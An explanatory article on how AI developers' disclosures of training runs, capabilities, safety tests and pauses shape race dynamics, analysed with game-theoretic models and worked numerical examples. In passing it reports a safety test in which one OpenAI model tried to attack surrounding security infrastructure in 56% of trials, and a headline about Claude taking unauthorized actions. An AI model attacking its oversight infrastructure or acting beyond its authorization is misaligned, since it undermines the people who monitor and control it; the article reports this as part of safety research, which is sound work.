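# Strategic disclosure of AI capabilities and whether developer competition becomes a leader-follower race

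## What developers reveal and how races are modelled

Strategic disclosure is an AI developer's choice of what to tell outsiders about its own progress, taking into account how rivals will react. A developer faces this choice whenever it starts a large training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model) or finds that an unreleased model can do something no earlier model could. It can announce the news at once, wait until the product goes on sale, or keep quiet. Rivals who hear the news may hurry, copy the method, give up, or decide they can take more care. Their reaction matters to everyone if hurrying makes an accident more likely. Researchers usually work out which reaction to expect with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

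### Four things a developer can reveal

A developer can disclose a training run, a capability result, a safety test or a decision to pause. Developers disclosed all four in 2026, and several of the disclosures came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about its model GPT-6 Astra.

Developers disclose details of their training runs at different stages. Open Athena published *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) on 2 September, at the start of the run, with a live public tracker and a forecast of the model's benchmark score once pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data) ends on 1 December. Microsoft released details of its MAI-Base-2 model on 15 October, after pretraining but before the later stages were complete. The run used 16,000 processors and took 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026).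 When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it described the model's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Among capability results, those about AI research itself bear most directly on a race. In 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how much its researchers used its own models in their daily work. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, used more than $600 worth of model time a day. OpenAI said it published the measurements to inform the public and encourage a norm of disclosure, within limits set by security and proprietary information.

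OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, two days before the model's release, describes a safety test that placed decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, with the commercial product's safeguards switched off. In the same document, OpenAI reported that Astra had discovered two unknown software flaws during another test and had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI had already warned on 7 August that it could not rule this out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Safety tests are harder to separate from capability results than they seem, because a rival who reads them learns both how dangerous the model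 is and how good it is.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which rewards shape a model's behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and announced the restart on 1 September.

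News of a training run or a pause shows a rival what the developer is doing. A capability result shows how advanced the developer's AI is, and a safety test shows how risky it would be to continue. In a formal model, these are separate quantities, and revealing one can shift a rival's behaviour in a different direction from revealing another.

### A race in one table

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simple but instructive model of a race, with the United States and China in mind. Two states each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.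 The winner receives a payoff A, and the loser receives B, since it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance drops to x, which is between zero and a half. If either state accelerates, both states' payoffs fall by c, even if the cautious state wins, to account for misuse, loss of control over the system and war between great powers.

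As an invented example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. A state that accelerates alone wins three times in four, so it expects 8 minus c, while its cautious rival expects 4 minus c. Each expects 6 if both are cautious and 6 minus c if both accelerate.

| State 1 | State 2 | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
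| Accelerated | Baseline | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. In a Nash equilibrium, both players are making their best responses, so neither gains by changing alone. With c at 1, accelerating is the best response both to a cautious rival (7 rather than 6) and to an accelerating one (5 rather than 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the RAND title. With c at 3, the best response to a cautious rival is caution (6 rather than 5), and the best response to an accelerating one is still to accelerate (3 rather than 1). There are now two equilibria, one where both are cautious and one where both accelerate, and each state will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.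 Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. The game changes from one type to the other where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra expected prize from accelerating, which is 2 in the example.

In this model, acceleration is a strategic complement, meaning that more of it by one player makes the other want more. Accelerating gains a state 2 − c if its rival is cautious and the full 2 if its rival is already racing, because in that case both incur c anyway. This result depends heavily on c being fixed, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions others might change. If the cost were instead 1 when one state accelerates and 5 when both do, accelerating would gain a state 1 against a cautious rival and lose it 2 against a racing one. Acceleration would then be a strategic substitute, where more by one player makes the other want less, and in equilibrium one state would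 race while the other stayed cautious.

### Seeing the other side's move

The states in the RAND model move simultaneously, which in game theory means that neither player knows the other's choice when making its own. A developer that starts a secret run in March and a rival that starts one in June are moving simultaneously if the rival does not know about the first run. Disclosure can turn this into a sequential game, in which one player acts and the other responds to what it has seen. If the first player also cannot undo its move, this is a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game.

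Sequential games yield to backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. Take the table with c at 3. If State 1 has visibly settled on the baseline pace, State 2 compares 6 with 5 and stays cautious too. If State 1 has accelerated, State 2 compares 3 with 1 and accelerates. State 1 can foresee both answers, so it is really choosing between 6 and 3, and it holds back. The mutual race was an equilibrium when nobody could see anything; now it is gone. With c at 1 the same exercise ends badly, since State 2 accelerates whatever it sees and State 1 would only be volunteering for 3 in place of 5. And where speed is a substitute, State 1 does best to accelerate in full view and let its rival back off, for 7 against 3. So visibility cures one race, leaves another as it was, and in the last case hands the prize to whoever moves first. (Abraham and colleagues use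 "first mover" for the state that reaches AGI first. Here the term means the player who commits first, who may well be behind in technology.)

Backward induction also rules out empty threats. When c is 3, State 2 might declare that it will accelerate whatever State 1 does. If State 1 believed this, it would accelerate too, and the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium. But if State 1 held back anyway, State 2 would be worse off carrying out its threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such strategies because it requires each player's strategy to be a best response from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches.

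All this assumes that the leader keeps to its opening move. OpenAI's pause on its largest run ended ten days after the announcement, and rivals could not read that it had ended until four days later. A competitor that had slowed down because of the August statement would have been relying on a longer pause than the company had promised.

Real races involve many decisions, so Abraham and colleagues add a version with rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the states collect interim returns from ordinary progress. One way to sustain restraint is a "grim trigger", in which both states stay at the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. When p is close to 1, so that AGI is probably some way off, the threat works as long as interim returns are higher when both states are cautious than when both accelerate. The threat fails in a standard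 repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, by backward induction. Nobody can punish defection after the last round, so both defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A state also cannot carry out the threat if it cannot tell whether its rival has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

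### What each side knows

A developer can see a rival's move without knowing how capable the rival is. Models of AI races distinguish three cases of what developers know about capability. Under public information, every developer knows everyone's capability. Under private information, each knows only its own. Under no information, no developer knows any capability, not even its own, which can describe a laboratory starting a training run with no firm idea how good the resulting model will be. Publishing a capability result shifts a race from the private case towards the public one. In the RAND model, the two states are identical and hold the same beliefs about prizes and risks, so the only thing hidden from each is the other's choice.

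A disclosure affects rivals only if they can believe it. Theorists distinguish verifiable disclosure, which a developer can withhold but not fake, from cheap talk, which has no direct consequences for the speaker and cannot be checked. Announcements of pauses tend to be close to cheap talk. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had already described the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That seems a fair reading. The prospectus makes the announcement somewhat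 more credible, but it does not let competitors confirm the dates.

### The price of safety, and who pays for a disaster

Nearly all of this assumes a safety-speed trade-off, in which resources or time given to safety are lost to winning the race. In the RAND model, this assumption is the condition that x is below one half. OpenAI's August figures support it. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped building new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

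Critics dispute the trade-off because some safety work also improves the product or makes the developer a more attractive employer. For example, a business can presumably let a model work on its files unsupervised if the model stays within its instructions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. If responsible practices attract talent and buyers, x rises towards one half and developers gain less from cutting corners on safety.

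The objection works best for safety measures that outsiders can notice and that do not slow the product. Some measures do slow it. OpenAI, for example, warned users that Astra's new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Amodei himself concluded in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer sufficient and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities, a delay that is hard to sell to anybody. The trade-off is therefore smaller than the simplest models suggest, but it probably still holds for the most burdensome precautions.

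The other essential assumption is that a disaster hurts every developer, whoever caused it. If c in the table is zero, a selfish state always accelerates. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) develops this idea more fully in an economic model of two firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum, and its capability accumulates. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. If the firms stop, the risk lasts until the threshold catches up, because they keep the capability they have already built.

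Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, but note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find restraint easier. Abraham and colleagues, however, point out that one state may be better than another at pushing the risk onto others. A developer in that position has less to fear from moving fast than the table implies.

The two models differ on what winning means. In the RAND model, exactly one state gets AGI and the game ends. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line, and a firm earns profits continuously, more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. (In the basic version each firm always sees the other's capability; they also study what happens when internal models stay hidden until release.) Assuming a single winner makes sense if the first AGI confers a lasting advantage. It fits the present market less well, since the leading American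 companies are often only a few months apart by Amodei's estimate, as Mathur reports it. The difference affects the incentive to accelerate. If the loser's payoff B in the example rises from 2 to 8, as might be right for a firm that comes second and goes on selling, the extra prize from accelerating falls from 2 to one half. Even the mild disaster cost of 1 is then enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where a developer that sees its rival holding back does better to hold back too.

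## When competition becomes a leader-follower game

Simultaneous competition between developers becomes a leader-follower game when one developer moves first, its choice is hard to undo, and the other sees that choice before making its own. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and Observability in Games* that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the advantage of going first.

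Let x be the first mover's choice and r(x) the second mover's best response to it. In a simultaneous game, a player picks x to maximise its payoff u(x, y), taking the rival's choice y as given. The first mover in a leader-follower game maximises u(x, r(x)) instead, because it knows that y will change with x. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium, one of the versions in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a second mover with several equally good responses is assumed to choose the one that suits the first mover best. The same paper cites von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that in a two-player game, a player who can commit, even to a randomised choice, gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The theorem compares committing only with moving at the same time, and going second may be better than either.

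### Front-runners, first movers and announcements

A front-runner need not be a first mover. Fudenberg and Koh call the more capable firm the leader and the other the follower, but in their model both firms choose a speed at every date and neither commits before the other. A laggard can move first by signing a non-cancellable contract for a huge data centre while the front-runner is still deciding how much to build. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and Abraham and colleagues use "first mover" to mean whichever side achieves AGI first.

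An announcement alone meets none of the three conditions. A laboratory that says it will slow down next spring has not yet chosen its spring speed and can drop the plan at any time. Its rivals have heard a forecast but have not observed a decision. The announcement begins to matter strategically when the laboratory backs it with a costly action, such as cancelling an order for chips. OpenAI's August pause was more than an announcement, but the company could end it at any time.

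### Moving first to take a larger share

In the standard economic example of a leader-follower game, two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that makes x while its rival makes y earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest at x = (12 − y)/2. The more the rival produces, the less the firm wants to produce, so outputs are strategic substitutes.

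If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm instead chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first firm knows that the second will respond to an output of x by producing (12 − x)/2. The first firm's profit is therefore x(12 − x)/2, which is highest when x is 6. The second firm then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. Compared with choosing simultaneously, the first firm gains 2 and the second loses 7.

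All three conditions are needed for this result. The first firm earns 18 only because it cannot change its output later. If it could, it would cut its output from 6 to 4.5 once the second firm had settled on 3, and earn 20.25. A rival who expected that cut would produce more than 3 from the start, and the first firm would lose its advantage.

This kind of commitment works by crowding out the rival. In AI, this would mean a developer visibly buying so much computing capacity that a competitor decides the market is too full to justify matching the purchase. The race between two states worked the same way when acceleration was a strategic substitute.

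### Moving first to slow a race

A hypothetical race between two laboratories works in the opposite way. Each laboratory picks a speed s between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, s/(s + t), where t is the rival's speed. Its safety, 1 − s, is the probability that its system works safely if it wins; otherwise the system causes a disaster. A laboratory gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s)/(s + t).

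A laboratory's best response to a rival's speed t is the speed s at which going slightly faster gains nothing. Setting the derivative of the payoff with respect to s to zero, with t fixed, gives s² + 2ts − t = 0, whose positive solution is r(t) = −t + √(t² + t). A laboratory facing a rival at speed 0.2 chooses 0.29, and one facing a rival at full speed chooses 0.41. The response rises with t throughout, so speeds are strategic complements.

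When the two laboratories choose their speeds simultaneously, both pick one third. Each wins half the time, and the winner is safe two times in three, so each laboratory's payoff is 0.333 and the risk of disaster is 33.3%.

Suppose instead that one laboratory commits to its speed s first and the other sees it before choosing its own speed, r(s). The total speed is then s + r(s), or √(s² + s), so the first mover maximises s(1 − s)/√(s² + s). The maximum is where 2s² + 3s − 1 = 0, at a speed of about 0.281, and the second mover responds with 0.319. Both have slowed down, and the risk of disaster drops to 30.1%. Both are also better off, with payoffs of 0.337 for the first mover and 0.362 for the second, which is faster and wins 53% of the time.

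The first mover slows down because its rival will partly follow. If it cut its speed to 0.281 in secret, with the rival still at one third, its payoff would be 0.329, less than if it had not slowed down. A visible slowdown that it could reverse would not help either. Once the rival had slowed to 0.319, the first mover would want to return to about 0.330, for a payoff of 0.341. A rival that foresaw this would not slow down as much.

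In this illustration, the first mover's payoff rises by about 1% and the second mover's by almost 9%. Near the simultaneous equilibrium, if one laboratory slows down by four units, its rival slows down by only about one. Other formulas would give different amounts, but Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, prove more generally that if one player's action hurts the other and actions are complements, a first mover chooses less of the action than it would in simultaneous play. Their proof assumes that each version of the game has a single equilibrium.

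Economists had noticed the difference between the two examples long before anyone applied it to AI. *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (Gal-Or, 1985) showed that the first of two identical players to move earns more than the second if best responses slope downwards, and less if they slope upwards. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) adds that, under fairly mild conditions, the second mover in a symmetric game earns either more than the first mover or less than it would have earned in simultaneous play. The laboratory that responds with 0.319 earns more than the first mover, while the firm with a profit of 9 earns less than it would have in simultaneous play.

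### When losing is worse than disaster

Tan reaches a much darker conclusion about races to AGI. In his model, the winner gains lasting dominance over the loser, so each side's fear of losing outweighs its other concerns. Because a catastrophe would strike both sides whoever caused it, it cancels out of the comparison each side uses to decide when to move, leaving each with a reason to move before the other.

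The invented race can show where the disagreement lies. So far, losing and causing a disaster have both had a payoff of 0, so a laboratory has been indifferent between them. Suppose each laboratory now counts any victory by its rival as a loss of 1. If they choose their speeds simultaneously, those speeds double to two thirds. If each counts a rival's victory as a loss of 3, both go at full speed, and moving first no longer helps. A laboratory that visibly halved its speed would still face a rival at full speed, and its payoff would fall from −1.5 to about −1.83.

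Whether visible restraint can slow a race therefore depends on whether developers consider losing worse than disaster. Tan's assumption seems plausible for two hostile governments that each expect the other to use AGI against them. It seems less plausible for companies that sell similar products, share many customers and expect to stay in business after a rival's next release. But a company whose leaders believe that only they can be trusted with AGI may rank the two outcomes as a hostile government would.

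### Who would choose to go first

Both examples took the order of moves as given. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) let the players choose when to move, which economists call endogenous timing. In one version, the players first decide simultaneously whether to act early or late, then announce their decisions and must keep to them. If both pick the same time, they play the simultaneous game. If they pick different times, the later player sees what the earlier one has done. With the payoffs from the two examples, the timing game looks like this.

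| Timing | Profits in the quantity game | Payoffs in the safety race |
|---|---|---|
| Both early, or both late | 16, 16 | 0.333, 0.333 |
| Player 1 early, player 2 late | 18, 9 | 0.337, 0.362 |
| Player 1 late, player 2 early | 9, 18 | 0.362, 0.337 |

In the quantity game, a firm does better by acting early whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 16 rather than 9 if the rival acts early, and 18 rather than 16 if the rival acts late. Both firms therefore act early, so they move simultaneously and neither becomes the leader.

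The safety race has two equilibria, and a different laboratory goes first in each. If a laboratory is sure that its rival will wait, it should move early and get 0.337 instead of 0.333, but it would much prefer the rival to go first. If both wait, they get the simultaneous result and its higher risk. An earlier version of von Stengel's paper (2003) suggests this as a reason timing is hard to settle in symmetric games, where both players want the same place in the order. An agreement that names which developer must stop first would remove the deadlock.

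Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann's theorem covers both results. When the players' actions hurt each other, the players move simultaneously if the actions are substitutes. If the actions are complements, one player moves first, and it can be either one. If the actions are complements for one player and substitutes for the other, the player for whom they are substitutes moves first.

This third case matters for races because it arises in an ordinary contest, where players spend effort to win a prize and there is no risk of disaster. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann cite earlier work on contests between a favourite, who has a better than even chance of winning, and an underdog. The favourite tries harder when the underdog does, but the underdog reduces its effort when the favourite tries harder. Under the theorem, the underdog therefore moves first and makes less effort than it would in simultaneous play,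 so the favourite can ease off too. In AI, this would mean that a laggard visibly limits its own effort and the front-runner waits to see it do so.

The safety race can also have a front-runner. Suppose one laboratory's speed counts double towards its chance of winning, so that it wins two times in three when both go equally fast. Speeds remain complements for both laboratories. In each pair of results below, the front-runner's figure comes first.

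| Order of moves | Speeds | Payoffs | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.285, 0.376 | 0.431, 0.248 | 32.1% |
| Front-runner first | 0.250, 0.366 | 0.433, 0.268 | 29.9% |
| Laggard first | 0.266, 0.303 | 0.468, 0.253 | 27.9% |

Each laboratory would still rather go second. The risk is lowest when the laggard goes first, mainly because the laggard is the more reckless of the two and slows down most when it has to go first. Public debate about whether the most advanced developer should pause first may therefore focus on the wrong company, although under a different formula the risk could be lower when the more advanced developer goes first.

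Hamilton and Slutsky's other version is closer to how companies behave, since companies don't announce a timetable. Each firm either fixes its quantity in the first period or waits and responds in the second. A firm that commits does not know whether its rival is committing too. If both firms in the quantity example commit to 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, attribute this concern to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that if committing is an advantage, every player has a reason to do it, and that a player may hold off for fear that both will commit, an outcome known as "Stackelberg war".

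Hamilton and Slutsky could show that one firm would lead, but not which. Van Damme and Hurkens choose between the two equilibria with a criterion called risk dominance, which selects the one that is less risky for players who are unsure which equilibrium the other has in mind. Suppose one firm in the quantity example has a production cost of 2 per unit and the other still has none. The high-cost firm gains little by committing alone (a profit of 8 rather than 7.1) and makes a loss of 4 if both commit. The low-cost firm gains more by committing alone (24.5 rather than 21.8) and still earns 7 if both commit. Committing is therefore less risky for the low-cost firm, so it goes first.

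When two players have two choices each, a shortcut for selecting between equilibria is to compare the products of the players' losses from abandoning each equilibrium alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is selected. In the early-or-late version of the safety race with a front-runner, the product is about four times larger for the equilibrium in which the laggard moves first. So the same test selects the stronger firm to lead in a contest over market share and the weaker one in a race over safety, at least with these numbers. Amir and Stepanova show in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that when firms compete on price, one with a large enough cost advantage does better by moving first, so results for evenly matched players may not generalise.

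A developer that releases a system later can also learn from what went wrong with its rival's, a benefit of waiting that none of these examples includes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to deploy a risky AI system too early if being first in the market is valuable. This is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. They also find that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's deployment, in which case too few deploy at all.

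### Credible slowness among several firms

With more than two developers, a visible commitment has to influence several rivals at once. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety work that lowers the risk of "doom". In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

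In the invented safety race, risk also rises with the number of laboratories. With n identical laboratories, each chooses a speed of (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is also the disaster risk. The risk is 33% with two laboratories, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it approaches 50% as more join.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI below that size, but above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

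Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe victory is worth 10 to the winner, doom is worth −20 to every firm, and the risk of doom is 40%. A firm certain of winning would expect 6 from the prize and −8 from doom, or −2 overall, so it would not build AGI if it were the only possible developer. But if an equally reckless rival is going ahead anyway, the firm expects −8 if it stays out and −5 if it enters, because entering gives it half the expected prize. Entering is better for the firm, even though both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. UChicago Harris suggests this may be why some company leaders warn about advanced AI while investing heavily in it. Those leaders may also sincerely want regulation, because rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure on each to cut corners.

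Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In markets with few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. A limit on computing power might therefore do harm in a small industry and good in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

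UChicago Harris describes commitment much as in the two-laboratory race. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down in response, which can leave every company better off. The paper's abstract is more cautious, stating that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments". The difference matters for policy because a firm that has committed to moving slowly is exposed if even one of several competitors doesn't slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a government project that enters the race and prioritizes safety. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

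### Second movers who are not rival developers

A developer can also be the leader in a game with the people who use its models. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study how a developer should release a model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer first commits to a release schedule. A defender, who repairs flaws, and an adversary, who exploits them, then respond to it.

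The defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the repair once the defender has distributed it. In each round, both players attempt one step, and the AI model each can use determines how likely the step is to succeed. Landolt and colleagues solve this contest by backward induction for every possible release schedule. The developer then picks a schedule by weighing the defender's welfare against the revenue it loses by delaying release.

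They find that giving both sides the new model at once does not help the defender and can harm it, because the adversary keeps its shorter route. Giving defenders early access opens a temporary gap in capability. Anthropic did something similar with its Claude Mythos Preview model, which Mozilla used to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. Early access remained the best policy across the range of capabilities that Landolt and colleagues tried. But they obtained those capability estimates from a panel of language models imitating expert forecasters, so their finding that defenders should get access first deserves more trust than the length of delay they recommend. Their analysis also assumes that the developer has no competitors. A rival that released an equally capable model to everyone during the early-access period would close the gap.

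Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a model provider and the businesses that build products on its model, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. The businesses then negotiate fees with it, choose how much safety training to add, and finally compete in a quantity game like the one above. The provider can foresee these later steps when it decides how much to invest.

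The provider may still invest too little in safety, because its fees recover only part of the money the businesses save when safer models cause fewer accidents. The businesses, by contrast, usually spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each hopes to gain on its competitors. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy deals with everyday errors such as bad advice or offensive replies and excludes catastrophic risks. In the main version of the model, an accident costs the provider nothing directly, unlike the shared disasters in models of AGI races.

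## Does knowing a rival's capability make a race more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build AI and concluded that the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and about their own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model and found that publishing capabilities makes a race safer than keeping them private, unless a small lead almost settles who wins.

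### A race that the highest score wins

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

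A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival builds a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing to a rival. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That is enough to overcome any difference in capability if μ is 0.5, but if μ is 5, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 1 in 64% of cases.

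Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the front-runner is ahead by a gap Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the laggard has to make up the gap by taking more risk, so it can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. If it accepts defeat, the front-runner's AI works with probability s and the laggard gets (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gains by undercutting if

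s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The front-runner wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/e), which means complete safety if the gap Δ is at least as large as e. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

With a gap of 0.3 and e at 1, the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If it chose 0.4, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.1, which is better than the 0 it would get from losing. With e at 0.5, the front-runner can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The laggard would then get 0.3 whether it undercut or lost, so it has no reason to undercut.

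The laggard's choice also matters, because a front-runner with no rival close behind would choose complete safety. In equilibrium, the laggard picks a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e, which brings the two scores level, and the front-runner wins the tie. When e is below 1, the model also has some less safe equilibria. In the second example, safety levels of 0.5 and 0.2 are also best responses to each other, although the laggard would regret winning with so few precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to disregard these equilibria. When they add luck to the race and then gradually remove it, the teams settle on the safest equilibrium.

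### How risk changes with what teams know

To compare the three information cases, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level, s. With two teams, each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a tiny amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by es. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by d in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s is μ/(2e), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

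If each of the two teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because a team pays for its low safety only if it wins, and a weak team seldom wins. The formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
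| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The no-information case is the safest in every row. But a team moves from that case to the private-information case by learning its own capability, even if no rival discloses anything. Armstrong and colleagues compare the no-information case to AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A laboratory that has trained and tested a model can't easily go back to not knowing its own capability.

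The difference between the last two columns is the effect of knowing a rival's capability, which raises the risk in some cases and lowers it in others. Armstrong and colleagues write that private information is safer than public when e is 1, but their formulas give the same risk for both whenever μ is 1 or less.

The tie occurs because disclosure makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose a front-runner has a capability of 0.8 and e is 1. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it does, it chooses a safety level equal to the gap between their capabilities. The rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so this level also averages 0.4.

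Knowing a rival's capability becomes more dangerous on balance when μ is well above 1. Safety can't exceed 1, so a gap of 1.5 makes the front-runner no safer than a gap of 1, while a gap of 0.1 is still just as dangerous. Lower enmity has the opposite effect. With e at 0.5, the same front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.53 if it can't see its rival, but an average of 0.69 if it can. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in their text that public information can be safer than private information when both μ and e are low, so the warning in their abstract is broader than their results support.

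The warning is strongest when capability matters far more than recklessness. All the risks are then small, but they are clearly smaller under private information. A dangerous winner under private information has to be weak, so every other team must be weak too. Under public information, the second team only has to be close behind the first for the race to be dangerous. As the relative importance of capability, μ, grows, the risk falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ under private information, where n is the number of teams, but only in proportion to 1/μ under public information.

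### Enmity and the number of teams

Reducing enmity between teams never raises the risk, whatever the teams know about capabilities. Under public information, halving enmity (e) doubles the front-runner's safety level, up to the maximum of 1. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

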